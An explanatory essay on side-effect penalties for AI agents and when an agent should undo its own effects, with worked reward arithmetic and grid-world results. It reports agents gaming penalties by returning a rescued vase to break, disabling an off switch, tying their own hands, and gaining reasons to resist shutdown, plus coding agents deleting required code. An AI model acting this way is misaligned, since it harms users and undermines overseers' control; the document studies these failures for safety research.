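# Repairing self-created danger: when an AI agent penalised for side effects should undo what it has done

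## What are side-effect penalties, and what does it mean to offset an effect?

A side-effect penalty, or impact penalty, reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how far the agent has changed its surroundings. AI safety researchers developed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually learns to prefer whatever earns the most. Designers write the reward for a particular task, and nobody can list everything the agent should leave alone while doing it. If a robot earns reward only for crossing a room quickly, it loses no reward by breaking a vase in its way. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that the agent did not need to have to achieve its objective.

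An agent penalised for every difference it has made can reduce its penalty by undoing things. Its users would want it to shut a door it opened, but not to destroy the object they sent it to save. People who cause a danger face much the same question about what they must put right, and courts and moral philosophers have worked on it for far longer than computer scientists have.

### The penalised reward

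The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, in which time runs in steps. At each step the world is in some state, meaning a complete description of how things stand. The agent chooses an action, the world passes to a next state that depends only on the current state and the action (chance may play a part), and the agent receives its reward. Side-effect researchers add a do-nothing action, which programmers call a no-op. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, assume that it has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. They then write the agent's total reward at each step as

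r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

or, without the time labels, r − β·d(s; s′). Here r is the task reward for taking action a. The letter s stands for the state the world has actually reached, and s′ for the baseline, the state with which designers compare it. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two into a number, and β sets how much weight that number carries against the task. The agent pays at every step, so a difference that lasts can cost it many times over.

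Designers rely on β to separate changes a task needs from changes it does not. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a vase on the shortest path and an omelette that requires broken eggs. Walking into the vase saves the agent only a little time, so even a modest penalty makes it go around. The same penalty does not outweigh the large reward for making the omelette. However, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that a designer who starts with a high β and lowers it in fixed steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

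*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives an earlier version of the formula, U = u − μR, where u stands for the AI's goal, R for its impact, and μ plays the same role as β. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted u to have an upper limit and R to have none, so that no amount of success could outweigh a very large impact. Their comparison world was one in which the AI had never been turned on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined the start signal running along a wire through an unstable gas that had a tiny chance of interrupting it.

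### Baselines and inaction rollouts

Later researchers mostly choose among three baselines. Suppose an agent starts work at noon in a kitchen where a person has a sandwich. The person eats the sandwich at 12:05. The agent moves a chair at 12:10. Its latest action is moving a cup at 12:11.

| Baseline | The comparison world | The kitchen in that world at 12:11 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent began | Sandwich whole, chair and cup in their old places |
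| Initial inaction | The world as it would now be had the agent done nothing since the start | Sandwich gone, chair and cup in their old places |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would now be had the agent done nothing in place of its last action only | Sandwich gone, chair moved, cup in its old place |

Under the starting-state baseline, the missing sandwich counts as a change even though the agent never touched it, which is the main reason researchers moved on to the other two baselines. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise version specifically to stop agents from undoing their own work.

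Comparing the actual state with the baseline at a single moment misses delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, as it is in the stepwise baseline. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing for the last step would not have saved it, so the vase is broken in the baseline too and the agent is never penalised. Designers fix this with an inaction rollout, a forecast of what happens from a given state if the agent does nothing from then on. They run one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state. The vase breaks in the first and survives in the second, so the agent is penalised when it lets go. Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at one later time step. Krakovna and colleagues, in the 2018 paper, add up the comparison over all later steps, giving distant ones less weight, so that they also count harm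 that would come after any single chosen step. Both methods require a model of the world good enough to predict what happens when the agent does nothing.

The penalty therefore depends heavily on what would happen if the agent did nothing, which is not always a good comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if its driver does nothing. An agent driving it under a stepwise penalty would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the default outcome already includes the crash. A baseline also does not describe what ought to happen. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020) in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, told a reader that it describes what happens by default, and that its purpose is to filter out effects the agent did not cause.

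### Two ways of measuring deviation

Relative reachability, the measure from the 2018 paper, is the average loss, across all possible states, in how easily the agent can get to each one from where things now stand, compared with the baseline. In symbols, with R(x; y) for the reachability of state y from state x,

d(s; s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Breaking a vase makes every state in which that vase is intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable. A simpler measure, which records only whether the agent can still return to the baseline, assigns the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Designers can also make R decrease with the number of steps needed to reach a state. This is called discounting, and it penalises the agent even for changes it could easily reverse.

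Attainable utility, a measure from Turner and colleagues, adds up how much the agent's ability to achieve each of a set of other goals has changed, whether up or down. Their experiments drew these goals at random, thirty by default, and found that as few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour in small grid worlds. They count gains as well as losses because an agent that hides from people who want to turn it off becomes better able to pursue nearly any goal, and a measure of losses alone would not penalise this.

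### The vase on the belt and the open door

The first of two stories that illustrate the offsetting problem involves a vase on a conveyor belt, which will fall off the end and break if nobody removes it. Krakovna and colleagues simulated this in 2018, giving the agent 50 points for taking the vase off the belt in an episode of 20 steps. They wanted the agent to take the vase off and then stay put. Under some penalties, it took the vase off, collected the points and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so these penalties counted an unbroken vase as a deviation. Turner and colleagues tell nearly the same story about a robot rewarded for rescuing things that people have thrown away by mistake. The robot rescues a vase, collects its reward and then disposes of the vase.

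Arbital's *Low impact*, an undated entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example similar to the belt, but grimmer. An AI must cure cancer with as little impact as possible. It treats the world's death rate as something it should not change, so after curing cancer it acts to keep the yearly death statistics where they were.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the second story. An agent has to open the front door of a house to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, wind blows in and knocks over a vase. If it closes the door behind it, the vase is safe and the agent can still get to the shop. Everyone wants the agent to undo its action here, but the stepwise baseline, which most researchers then preferred, gives it no reason to. In other versions, Krakovna replaces the wind with strangers or burglars who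 come in through the open door. The 2020 post has a version on the road, where an agent has accelerated towards its destination and must brake for a pedestrian at a red light. Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, had earlier proposed a case with the same structure, in which an agent builds a nuclear power plant and ought to clean up the resulting pollution.

An agent offsets an effect when it undoes or counteracts what its own earlier action caused, as in putting the vase back or closing the door. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues listed offsetting among the bad incentives that a good penalty should avoid, but they were considering only cases like the belt. By 2020 they counted closing the door as offsetting too, and concluded that some offsetting is desirable. Lindner and colleagues also use the word neutrally. The definition includes "counteracts" because an agent can offset an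 effect without restoring anything. The braking car does not return to where it set off, and the cancer-curing AI leaves the cure in place while it cancels out the lives saved.

A task effect is a change that is part of what the task was meant to achieve, such as the vase being safely off the belt. The open door is not a task effect, because the agent opened it only to get to the shop, and the broken vase in the hallway is even further from being one. Krakovna's 2020 post uses the term and notes that such effects are difficult to identify.

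A remedial duty is a duty to avert, undo or make good harm that arises from one's own earlier actions. The term comes from law and moral philosophy, and researchers who study side-effect penalties do not use it, but it fits what they want from the agent at the door. A houseguest who opened that door on a windy day would have a reason to close it that a passer-by lacks, and courts sometimes hold people responsible for failing to avert a danger they created. No term in r − β·d(s; s′) directly represents such a duty. The formula penalises differences from a baseline, and the agent's role in causing a danger affects the penalty only through the designer's choice of s′ and d.

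### What separates the two cases

Most of the research on these penalties dates from 2017 to 2021, and it did not settle when an agent should offset its effects. In January 2021, Lindner and colleagues compared the belt and door examples, called offsetting "still an unsolved problem" and asked for a new baseline that would allow desirable offsetting and prevent the undesirable kind. That May, Krakovna told the AXRP podcast that she had no good answer about which baseline was right. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) used the door example again to argue that some offsetting is desirable. They also warned that reversing a change may do serious harm once other people have made plans around it.

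Work since then has largely accepted the older designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline from 2019, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises the side-effects literature in a paragraph whose examples all date from 2017 to 2020. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) observe in *Small agents should know what their tools do* that, for agents built on language models, researchers have mostly addressed unwanted changes at the evaluation stage, by testing what an agent does.

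So the question from 2021 is still why undoing is wrong at the belt but required at the door. The outward pattern of behaviour can't explain the difference, because it is much the same in both cases. The agent makes a change on the way to its reward and then has the chance to reverse it, and in the bad outcome the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues in 2020, and Lindner and colleagues after them, distinguish the cases by the purpose of the task. Getting the vase off the belt was the purpose, whereas opening the door was only a step towards something else.

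The two cases also differ in whether the agent created the danger. The belt was already carrying the first vase towards the end of the belt before the agent did anything, so the agent removed a danger it had not made. The wind could reach the other vase only because the agent had opened the door.

The two stories differ in both respects at once, so they cannot show which difference matters. To separate the two, suppose that an agent lifts a vase off a belt only because the vase is blocking its way to a goal on the other side. Nobody asked for a rescue, so the vase's safety is not a task effect, and under the test of purpose the agent would be free, or even encouraged, to put the vase back. Putting it back still looks wrong.

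Now suppose that the task is to air the house. The user wants the door open, but the wind still threatens the vase. Because the agent created the danger, it should presumably protect the vase, perhaps by moving it out of the draught. The test of purpose can allow for this by counting the open door, but not the toppling vase, as a task effect. That seems fair, but the designer must then classify each effect of an action separately, and explain why the agent should guard against this one when the easiest way to do so, shutting the door, would defeat the task.

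## Why do the usual baselines reward either all undoing or none?

The reward r − β·d(s; s′) penalises the agent only for differing from the baseline, so whether it gains by undoing an effect depends on when the penalty applies and whether the agent can stop incurring it. For example, suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for completing its task, d is 1 on any step when the world differs from the baseline and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.05.

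### The belt

Under the initial inaction baseline, the comparison world is one in which the vase rides to the end of the belt and breaks. An agent that lifts the vase off and stays put for ten steps pays 0.05 on each of them and finishes with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An agent that puts the vase back after three steps pays for only those three and finishes with 0.85. (The returned vase breaks slightly later than it would have done, which the sum ignores.)

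Adjusting β doesn't remove the incentive to put the vase back. Over n steps, an agent that rescues the vase and leaves it safe earns 1 − βn, while one that puts it back after k steps earns 1 − βk. Since k is smaller than n, putting it back earns more for every β above zero, and a larger β widens the gap. At β = 0.2, rescuing the vase and leaving it safe earns −1, which is worse than never touching it, while rescuing it and putting it back still earns 0.4.

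With the stepwise baseline and its rollouts, the agent is penalised for the whole difference between the two forecasts at the moment it acts. If each forecast runs for ten steps, an action that changes what happens to the vase incurs a single penalty of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Lifting the vase incurs this penalty, but staying put afterwards adds nothing, because the baseline now includes the rescued vase too. Putting the vase back would change what happens to it a second time and add another 0.5, reducing the agent's net reward to zero.

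Those figures are for a measure that counts every change, as attainable utility does. If the measure counts only losses, lifting the vase incurs no penalty, since nothing has become harder to achieve, and putting it back incurs a penalty of 0.5. With either measure, putting the vase back leaves the agent 0.5 worse off, so the agent doesn't put it back.

### The door

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the shop. Under the stepwise baseline, it is penalised 0.5 for opening the front door, because the wind knocks over the vase in the forecast with the door open but not in the forecast with it shut. At the next step, doing nothing would let the vase fall, so shutting the door changes what happens to the vase again. A measure that counts every change adds another penalty of 0.5 for this, so an agent that shuts the door finishes with 0 and one that leaves it open finishes with 0.5.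 A measure that counts only losses adds no penalty for shutting the door, but the first penalty remains, so both agents finish with 0.5.

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues write that the stepwise baseline gives the agent an incentive to leave the door open. Strictly, this is true only of a measure that counts every change. If the measure counts only losses, the agent is indifferent, and it will leave the door open if shutting it has any small disadvantage, such as a moment's delay in reaching the shop.

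The initial inaction baseline gets this story right. The comparison world is a house with its door shut and its vase intact. If the agent leaves the door open for ten steps it pays 0.5, and if it shuts the door after one step it pays 0.05. (The agent's own absence from the house is also a difference, but it is the same in both cases.)

| Story | Baseline and measure | Agent leaves its action standing | Agent undoes its action |
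|---|---|---|---|
| Belt | Initial inaction | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Belt | Stepwise, every change counts | 0.5 | 0 |
| Belt | Stepwise, only losses count | 1 | 0.5 |
| Door | Initial inaction | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Door | Stepwise, every change counts | 0.5 | 0 |
| Door | Stepwise, only losses count | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The stepwise penalty can also stop the agent from going out. If β doubles, the penalty for opening the door is 1, which equals the full value of the errand, even though the agent could have gone out, shut the door and harmed nothing. Lindner and colleagues trace this kind of failure to the rollout, which assumes that the agent takes its current action and then never acts again. An agent considering a jump has to assess it as if it could do nothing about the landing. They suggest running the forecast with the agent's actual policy instead. An agent that planned to shut the door would then receive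 no penalty for opening it. But once the door was open, shutting it would still count as a departure from the default, so the agent would have no more reason than before to carry out its plan. Leaving out the rollouts altogether is no better, because the agent would then never be penalised for the vase, as with the one dropped from a tall building.

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo only when the undoing is a separate, later action. Suppose the agent builds a machine with a button that makes it lift the vase off the belt and set it back down three steps later. The forecast after pressing the button differs from the default for only three steps, so the penalty is 0.15 and the agent keeps 0.85. That is more than the 0.5 it would get for a rescue that leaves the vase off the belt, under a measure that counts every change. For the same reason, the agent would gain by fitting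 a spring to close the front door behind it before going out. The baseline therefore rewards both kinds of undoing, but only if the agent arranges them in advance.

### The red light

The 2020 post by Vika sets a version of the door story on a road, where the possible harm is greater. A car has to travel along a straight road from A to B. Once it accelerates, it keeps moving at a constant speed unless the agent intervenes. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light, so the agent should accelerate, stop at the light and then accelerate again.

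Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for arriving and a penalty of 5 for a forecast in which the pedestrian dies. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent gets the penalty when it first accelerates, because the car would hit the pedestrian if the agent did nothing more. By the time the car nears the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so driving on adds no further penalty. Braking changes the default, so a measure that penalises every change adds another 5 without removing the first penalty. The agent totals 5 if it runs the pedestrian over and 0 if it stops and then arrives. Under the initial inaction baseline, the comparison is with a world in which the car never left A and the pedestrian is alive, so the agent has a reason to brake.

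Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the 2017 paper on low-impact AI, replied under the post that the example shows why a penalty must depend partly on what an effect means, since a dead pedestrian is bad but a pigeon flying up from the road is fine. Vika answered that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, including the pigeon's flight, and that the deviation measure should then give the pedestrian's death more weight. That seems right about pigeons, but it does not help with the belt, where the effect that the agent should leave alone is large.

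Another reader proposed comparing both options with the present state of the world. Killing someone is a bigger change from the present than stopping a car, so the agent would brake. Alexander Turner, who had introduced the stepwise baseline, liked the idea but thought it would give an agent strong reasons to avoid being shut down, because a running agent would count its own shutdown as a very large change.

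Krakovna concluded, in both the post and the 2020 paper, that designers should return to the initial inaction baseline and deal with the belt by changing the task reward. They would lose a practical advantage of the stepwise baseline, which depends only on the previous state and so suits standard learning algorithms. The initial inaction baseline also depends on how many steps have passed since the start. To work around this, Krakovna suggests in the post picking one state at random from the inaction forecast, or computing a single penalty at the outset from two forecasts, one in which the agent follows its policy and one in which it does nothing.

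### What the grid worlds tested

The belt simulation comes from the revised 2019 version of Krakovna and colleagues' paper. It is one of several grid worlds, small boards where an agent moves one square at a time. The agent used tabular Q-learning, meaning that it kept a table of estimates of how much reward would follow each action in each state, and corrected them by trial and error. It played 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000.

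They combined the three baselines with eight versions of the deviation measure, which gave 24 penalties, and averaged each penalty's results over 20 runs. The versions were based on relative reachability, attainable utility, and a simpler measure called unreachability, which considers only returning to the baseline state. They ran the two reachability measures with and without discounting, but ran attainable utility only with discounting because its undiscounted estimates did not converge. For relative reachability and attainable utility, they tried both counting only losses and counting every change. A score of 1 meant that the vase ended up safe, and 0 meant that the agent had put it back and it had broken.

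All eight measures did well with the stepwise and starting-state baselines. With the initial inaction baseline, five made the agent put the vase back. A sixth, discounted losses-only attainable utility, sometimes did too, which the paper attributes to estimates that had not settled. The other two, undiscounted unreachability and undiscounted losses-only relative reachability, avoided this behaviour.

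The failures are stronger evidence against the penalties because the experimenters tuned β to favour them. For each penalty, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on what the designer wanted, which the agent never saw. Discounted relative reachability still scored 0. This agrees with the arithmetic above, in which no positive β stops the agent from putting the vase back.

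Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with a different kind of agent, which planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. Two penalties with the initial inaction baseline, one using attainable utility and the other discounted relative reachability, led the agent to return the vase to the belt. With the stepwise baseline, it left the vase where it was.

The two penalties that passed with the initial inaction baseline did so because they gave the agent nothing to offset. An undiscounted measure depends only on whether a state is still reachable, however many steps that takes. An agent that has taken the vase off the belt can always put it back, so it has lost no reachable states and receives no penalty. Discounting brings back a small penalty, because some states are now a few steps further away, and the agent incurs it on every step until it returns the vase. Counting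 gains as well as losses also brings back a penalty, because a rescued vase makes states reachable that a broken one does not, and undiscounted relative reachability did produce offsetting when it counted both.

By its definition, undiscounted relative reachability with losses only should also handle the door story correctly. While the door stands open and the vase is whole, the agent has lost nothing, since it could still go back and shut the door. If the vase breaks, the agent can no longer reach any state with that vase intact, and it is penalised on every remaining step. So combining this measure with the initial inaction baseline appears to get both stories right, and Krakovna and colleagues rank the combination among their best performers.

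This combination has serious drawbacks. It ignores any change that the agent could reverse, whether or not it ever does, so an agent could leave every drawer in the house open without penalty. In another of the experiments, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the initial inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to disable the switch when they counted only losses, but not when they counted every change. The combination also fails to protect the rescued vase. Once the vase in the comparison world has broken, the agent receives no penalty for smashing the real one. It therefore has no incentive to put the vase back on the belt, but it also has no incentive to avoid breaking the vase if it later gets in the way.

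The starting-state baseline also gives the right result in both stories, since the vase starts out whole in each. But in a sushi restaurant where a dish travels along a belt towards a hungry customer, this baseline made agents using relative reachability or attainable utility take the dish off the belt so that the customer could not eat it. It also succeeds with the vase partly by luck, because the task there was to preserve something that already existed. If the task were to carry the vase to another shelf, with a single reward on arrival, the agent would do better by carrying it back afterwards.

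The belt experiment is also limited because an agent with no side-effect penalty scored 0.98 on it. The experiment can show that a penalty causes harmful undoing, but not that a penalty prevents harm, and a penalty that never rewards undoing is bound to do well. A test of the door or the red light would put the stepwise baseline at a disadvantage, but there seems to be no published experiment on either. When Krakovna and colleagues presented the door example in 2020, their experiments covered interference, as in the sushi restaurant, and ordinary side effects such as pushing boxes into corners.

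Later tests of any kind of offsetting are hard to find. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) ran new experiments with agents that treat the task and the impact as separate objectives instead of adding them together. Their summary of the results covers how well such agents balance the two objectives and the problems caused by noisy estimates, but not offsetting. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* adopts the stepwise baseline for the reasons Turner's group gave in 2019: the agent is not penalised repeatedly for a single action, and doing nothing carries no penalty. It also penalises only harmful changes, so shutting the door is neither penalised nor rewarded.

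### Agents that tie their own hands

In a comment on Vika's post, Armstrong raised a different objection, that the stepwise penalty makes an agent dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it would give up some reward now to restrict what it can choose later.

His example has a robot that earns a reward for stepping on a blue button. The penalty is based on changes in its ability to reach a single other goal, stepping on a red button, which is worth less the longer it takes to reach. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three squares of the red one, so this ability keeps changing and the robot is penalised for each change. A detour of 46 steps reduces the penalty but delays the reward. The robot does better than on either route if it can disable its own ability to move south, the direction of the red button, for long enough. It is penalised once for doing so,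 but the red button then takes equally long to reach from wherever the robot stands, so it can follow the direct route without further penalty.

The robot was never going to go south, and it restricted that option only because the penalty depends on it. A real system could do something similar by keeping its measured abilities constant while otherwise acting freely.

Although Armstrong aimed the objection at the stepwise baseline, it applies equally to the other two. Under either, the comparison robot stands still, seven squares from the red button, and the real robot gains by making sure that it could not reach the button any sooner than the comparison robot could. The deviation measure causes this problem. Attainable utility depends on the best that the agent could do with its available actions, so removing an action changes the penalty. Relative reachability has the same weakness because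 it assumes the best available route to each state. If the measure depended only on the condition of the world, such as whether the vase was broken, the agent would generally gain nothing by restricting itself.

Inconsistency is therefore a poor reason for choosing one baseline over another. It also doesn't explain why the stepwise agent leaves the door open. In the calculations above, that agent never prefers shutting the door, whether it is indoors or already outside, so it isn't abandoning an earlier plan to shut it.

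### A limited window

Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise between the two inaction baselines. The agent chooses a whole plan for a fixed number of steps, rather than one action at a time, and compares the result with a world in which it does nothing for that period. When the period ends, the current state of the world becomes the new starting point. Within each period, the comparison works like the initial inaction baseline, so the agent has a reason to undo what it does. Changes from earlier periods are already part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to reverse them.

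This addresses their concern about undoing changes that people have planned around, such as a footbridge that a robot built last year and people now cross to get to work. Shutting a door a few seconds after opening it carries no such risk.

With a window of five steps, the agent earns 0.95 if it shuts the door after one step and 0.75 if it leaves the door open. But with the same window, it also earns more for putting the vase back on the belt after three steps (0.85) than for leaving it safe (0.75). Shortening the window does not reliably fix this, because how long an agent takes to undo something has little to do with whether it should. A window of two steps would remove the incentive to put the vase back after three steps, but not if the agent could do it in one. It would also remove the incentive to shut a door that had to stay open for three steps while the agent carried something through.

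Another problem, which Naiff and Goel acknowledge, is that the agent would escape the penalty for harm that arrives after the window closes. A designer could catch this harm by adding an inaction rollout at the end. But an agent that opened the door on the last step would then be penalised for the vase immediately, and the next window's baseline would already include the open door, leaving the agent in the same position as the stepwise agent. The same happens if the agent reconsiders its plan at every step and starts a new window each time, as many planning systems do. The window works as intended only if the agent sticks to the plan it chose at the start, even when something unexpected happens halfway through.

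Naiff and Goel accept that their window would permit some undesirable undoing, but suggest that this may not be too bad over a short period. That is plausible where people can easily repair the damage afterwards, but in the conveyor belt example a few steps are enough to break the vase permanently.

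## Can the task reward tell the agent which effects to leave in place?

Vika's 2020 proposal keeps the initial inaction baseline, even though this baseline encourages the agent to put the vase back on the belt as well as to shut the door. The proposal relies on the task reward to protect the effects that should stay. In the original belt story, the agent receives a single reward when it lifts the vase. Under the proposal, it receives a reward at every step while the task remains done, so it loses all later rewards if it puts the vase back.

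The argument for using the task reward is that designers have to describe the task anyway, whereas they can't list everything the agent should leave alone. Vika counts the task's intended effects as part of what the agent should do. Designers already rely on the reward in a similar way, since the penalty applies to all impact and the reward has to compensate for the penalty on whatever impact the task needs.

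Krakovna and colleagues repeat the proposal in an appendix to their 2020 paper, suggesting a reward of 1 for each state in which the vase is intact, or off the belt, and 0 otherwise. Neither publication reports an experiment on it, but a short calculation shows how it would work.

### How large the reward must be

Suppose, as before, that d is 1 whenever the world differs from the baseline, that β is 0.05 and that the example runs for ten steps. The agent now receives a reward ρ on each step when the vase is whole and off the belt. If it leaves the vase off the belt for all n steps, it earns n(ρ − β), and if it puts the vase back on the belt after k steps, it earns k(ρ − β).

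| Reward per step (ρ) | Never touches the vase | Puts it back after three steps | Leaves it safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.85 | 9.5 |

The agent leaves the rescued vase in safety whenever ρ is greater than β. If ρ is less than β, the agent does best by never touching the vase, so the task fails. No value of ρ makes it best to rescue the vase and then return it. A reward of 0.1 per step therefore removes the incentive to put the vase back, even though it adds up to 1, the same total as the single reward in the earlier calculations.

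That result depends on a constant penalty, and a real one may grow. While the vase in the comparison world is still on the belt, the two worlds differ only in the vase's position, so d might be 0.2 on a graded measure, for a penalty of 0.01. Once that vase breaks, d rises to 1 and the penalty to 0.05. With ρ at 0.03, the agent gains 0.02 a step at first and loses 0.02 a step afterwards, so it does best by rescuing the vase and putting it back when the penalty rises. The designer therefore has to set ρ above the largest penalty the task effect will ever incur. That maximum is easy enough to guess for a vase but much harder for the AI that cures cancer, because its world may differ more from the baseline every year as the people it saved go on working and having children.

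The 2020 paper treats "intact" and "off the belt" as interchangeable conditions for the reward, but a broken vase on the floor is also off the belt. An agent rewarded for any vase off the belt can lift the vase off, wait for the comparison vase to break and then smash its own. It keeps the reward and avoids further penalties. Rewarding an intact vase prevents this, but gives the agent a reason to guard the vase against its owner, who may want to throw it away.

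Describing the task well enough is harder than the argument implies. Lindner and colleagues observe that designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt. They leave out the consequences they wanted from the task, because in all but simple tasks nobody could assign a reward to each one.

### Restarting the baseline at each reward

Vika offers a fallback for designers who cannot write such a reward. The agent keeps its single reward, but whenever it receives one, the initial inaction baseline restarts from the current state. From then on, the agent's effects are measured against what would happen if it did nothing after receiving the reward. This assumes that rewards are rare and that the designer has not added shaping terms, which are small extra rewards for progress towards the goal.

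The fallback works in the belt example. The agent lifts the vase, receives its reward of 1, and the baseline restarts with the vase safe. Leaving it there adds no penalty, while putting it back after three steps would add a penalty of 0.05 on each of the remaining seven steps.

In the door example, suppose the agent leaves the door open and reaches the shop before the wind gets up. When it receives its reward, the baseline restarts with the door open, so the vase later falls in the comparison world as well as in the real one. Without a further penalty, the agent is never penalised for the vase. Vika therefore adds inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. With a ten-step forecast, the agent receives a penalty of 0.5 at the shop for the open door and the coming damage, which it can avoid by shutting the door on the way out.

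But suppose the agent believed it had shut the door, and realises at the shop that the latch did not catch. The vase is still standing, and there is time to go back. The new baseline already includes the open door and the vase's fall, so the agent, like the stepwise agent, gains nothing by going home to prevent it. If the forecast at the restart included the damage, the agent has already received the penalty, and going back would not cancel it. With the plain initial inaction baseline, the agent would still have a reason to return.

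The designer could fix this by cancelling the penalty when the agent saves the vase in the hallway but not when it puts the other vase back on the belt. To do that, the designer would again need to know which effects belong to the task.

The fallback also gets worse as rewards become more frequent. If a shopping agent is rewarded for each item on a list, the baseline restarts at the first item. If the agent is rewarded on every step, the baseline restarts every step and becomes the stepwise baseline. So a designer can't combine the fallback with a reward for every state in which the task remains done.

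### Three objections and some replies

Lindner and colleagues raised three objections to the state-based reward in 2021. One is that a state in which the task is complete may still contain harm, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing effects it should leave in place may also be large enough to make it pursue that state despite the harm.

Relative reachability, for example, is an average of losses that each lie between 0 and 1, so it can never exceed 1, and a designer who sets ρ above β protects any task effect, however large. The same bound limits the penalty for all other damage to β on any step, so the agent would wreck the house if it could not finish the task otherwise.

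Even a short delay can change whether the agent undoes an effect. In the door story, shutting the door after one step instead of leaving it open for ten reduces the agent's total penalty by 0.45. But shutting it takes a step, so if the agent receives a reward of ρ for each step it spends at the shop, it loses ρ. It therefore shuts the door only if ρ is below 0.45, while the belt story requires ρ to be above 0.05. The suggested reward of 1 is too high for the door story unless the story lasts more than 21 steps.

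A designer could reply by setting ρ only slightly above the penalty for the task effect, so that any serious extra damage would make the task not worth doing. This should work where the designer can calculate that penalty in advance. But to calculate it, the designer must already know which changes count as task effects and how the measure will score them, and could then exempt those effects from the penalty instead.

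Another objection is that many tasks have no finished state, and the agent collects rewards at various times as it works. This matters less for tasks such as keeping a room warm, where designers would naturally reward every step at the right temperature anyway. It matters a great deal for a taxi, where the task effect of a ride is that the passenger has arrived at the station, and the passenger then boards a train. An agent rewarded for every step the passenger remained at the station would have a reason to keep the passenger there.

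The remaining objection is that the agent guarding the vase has a new reason to resist shutdown. An agent that has already received its only reward loses nothing if someone turns it off, but with ρ at 1 and ten steps left, this agent would lose 9.5. A designer could remove most of that reason by scoring the vase's condition for a fixed number of steps whether or not the agent is running. The agent would then lose nothing by being turned off, provided the vase stayed safe without it. This does not help when the task needs continuous work, such as heating a room that goes cold when the agent stops.

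### Means and consequences

Lindner and colleagues propose that the agent undo instrumental effects, which it produced only as a means to the task, and leave the consequences of completing the task, rather than rely on the reward to distinguish them. For tasks with a goal state, they sketch a formal version using a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A new baseline would prevent the agent from interfering with whatever the goal state causes and let it offset everything else. They leave tasks without a goal state as an open problem.

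To decide which of the things it put up should be removed, an agent has to know what the finished work still depends on. If it puts up a scaffold to paint a house, it should take the scaffold down afterwards, since the scaffold was only a means. But if it props up a ceiling while replacing a wall, the finished ceiling may rest on one of the props, which is then part of the result.

Coding agents often get this wrong. *RepoClean* (2026) tests them on removing obsolete code from software projects while keeping everything the current version needs. In one task, the model DeepSeek kept an obsolete method for saving an object's state and added another for restoring it. In a second, Kimi deleted an interface the program required, then wrote a test to check that it was gone. That test passed, but one of the project's existing test files stopped working. All seven models broke test files that had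 previously passed, in 115 runs altogether. The agents had not written the obsolete code themselves, so they may do better with leftovers whose purpose they remember.

*KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that sorts its files as it creates them, so that it does not have to judge later which to keep. It must write scratch files to one temporary folder, delete them all before finishing, and list the folder's contents to confirm that they are gone. It may not report success while any remain. The rule is simple and easy to check, but it covers only changes that the agent recognised as temporary when it made them.

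A different problem arises when the user wants a temporary effect. If an agent closes a road to mend a pipe, the closure is a means, and the agent should reopen the road. If the user asks it to close the road for a marathon, the closure is the goal, and under the test of means and consequences the agent should leave the road closed. Yet everyone expects the road to be open again that evening, and the user may not have thought it necessary to say so.

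Agents often miss unstated requirements like these. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated requests, each with conditions that the user would expect the model to meet but had not stated. The best model met all the conditions in only 48.3% of the scenarios. During development, the researchers discarded scenarios that every frontier model passed, so the figure describes hard cases rather than everyday ones.

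The third case is a by-product that the user comes to value. Suppose an agent digs a pit for clay to build a garden wall. The pit fills with rain, frogs move in, and the user grows fond of the pond. Under the test, the agent should fill in the pit because it was only a means, and with an initial inaction baseline the agent is penalised on every step until it does. But the user now wants the pond left alone, and neighbours who have come to rely on it may want the same. No causal graph drawn when the agent started digging could have shown that the pond should stay, because it became valuable only later.

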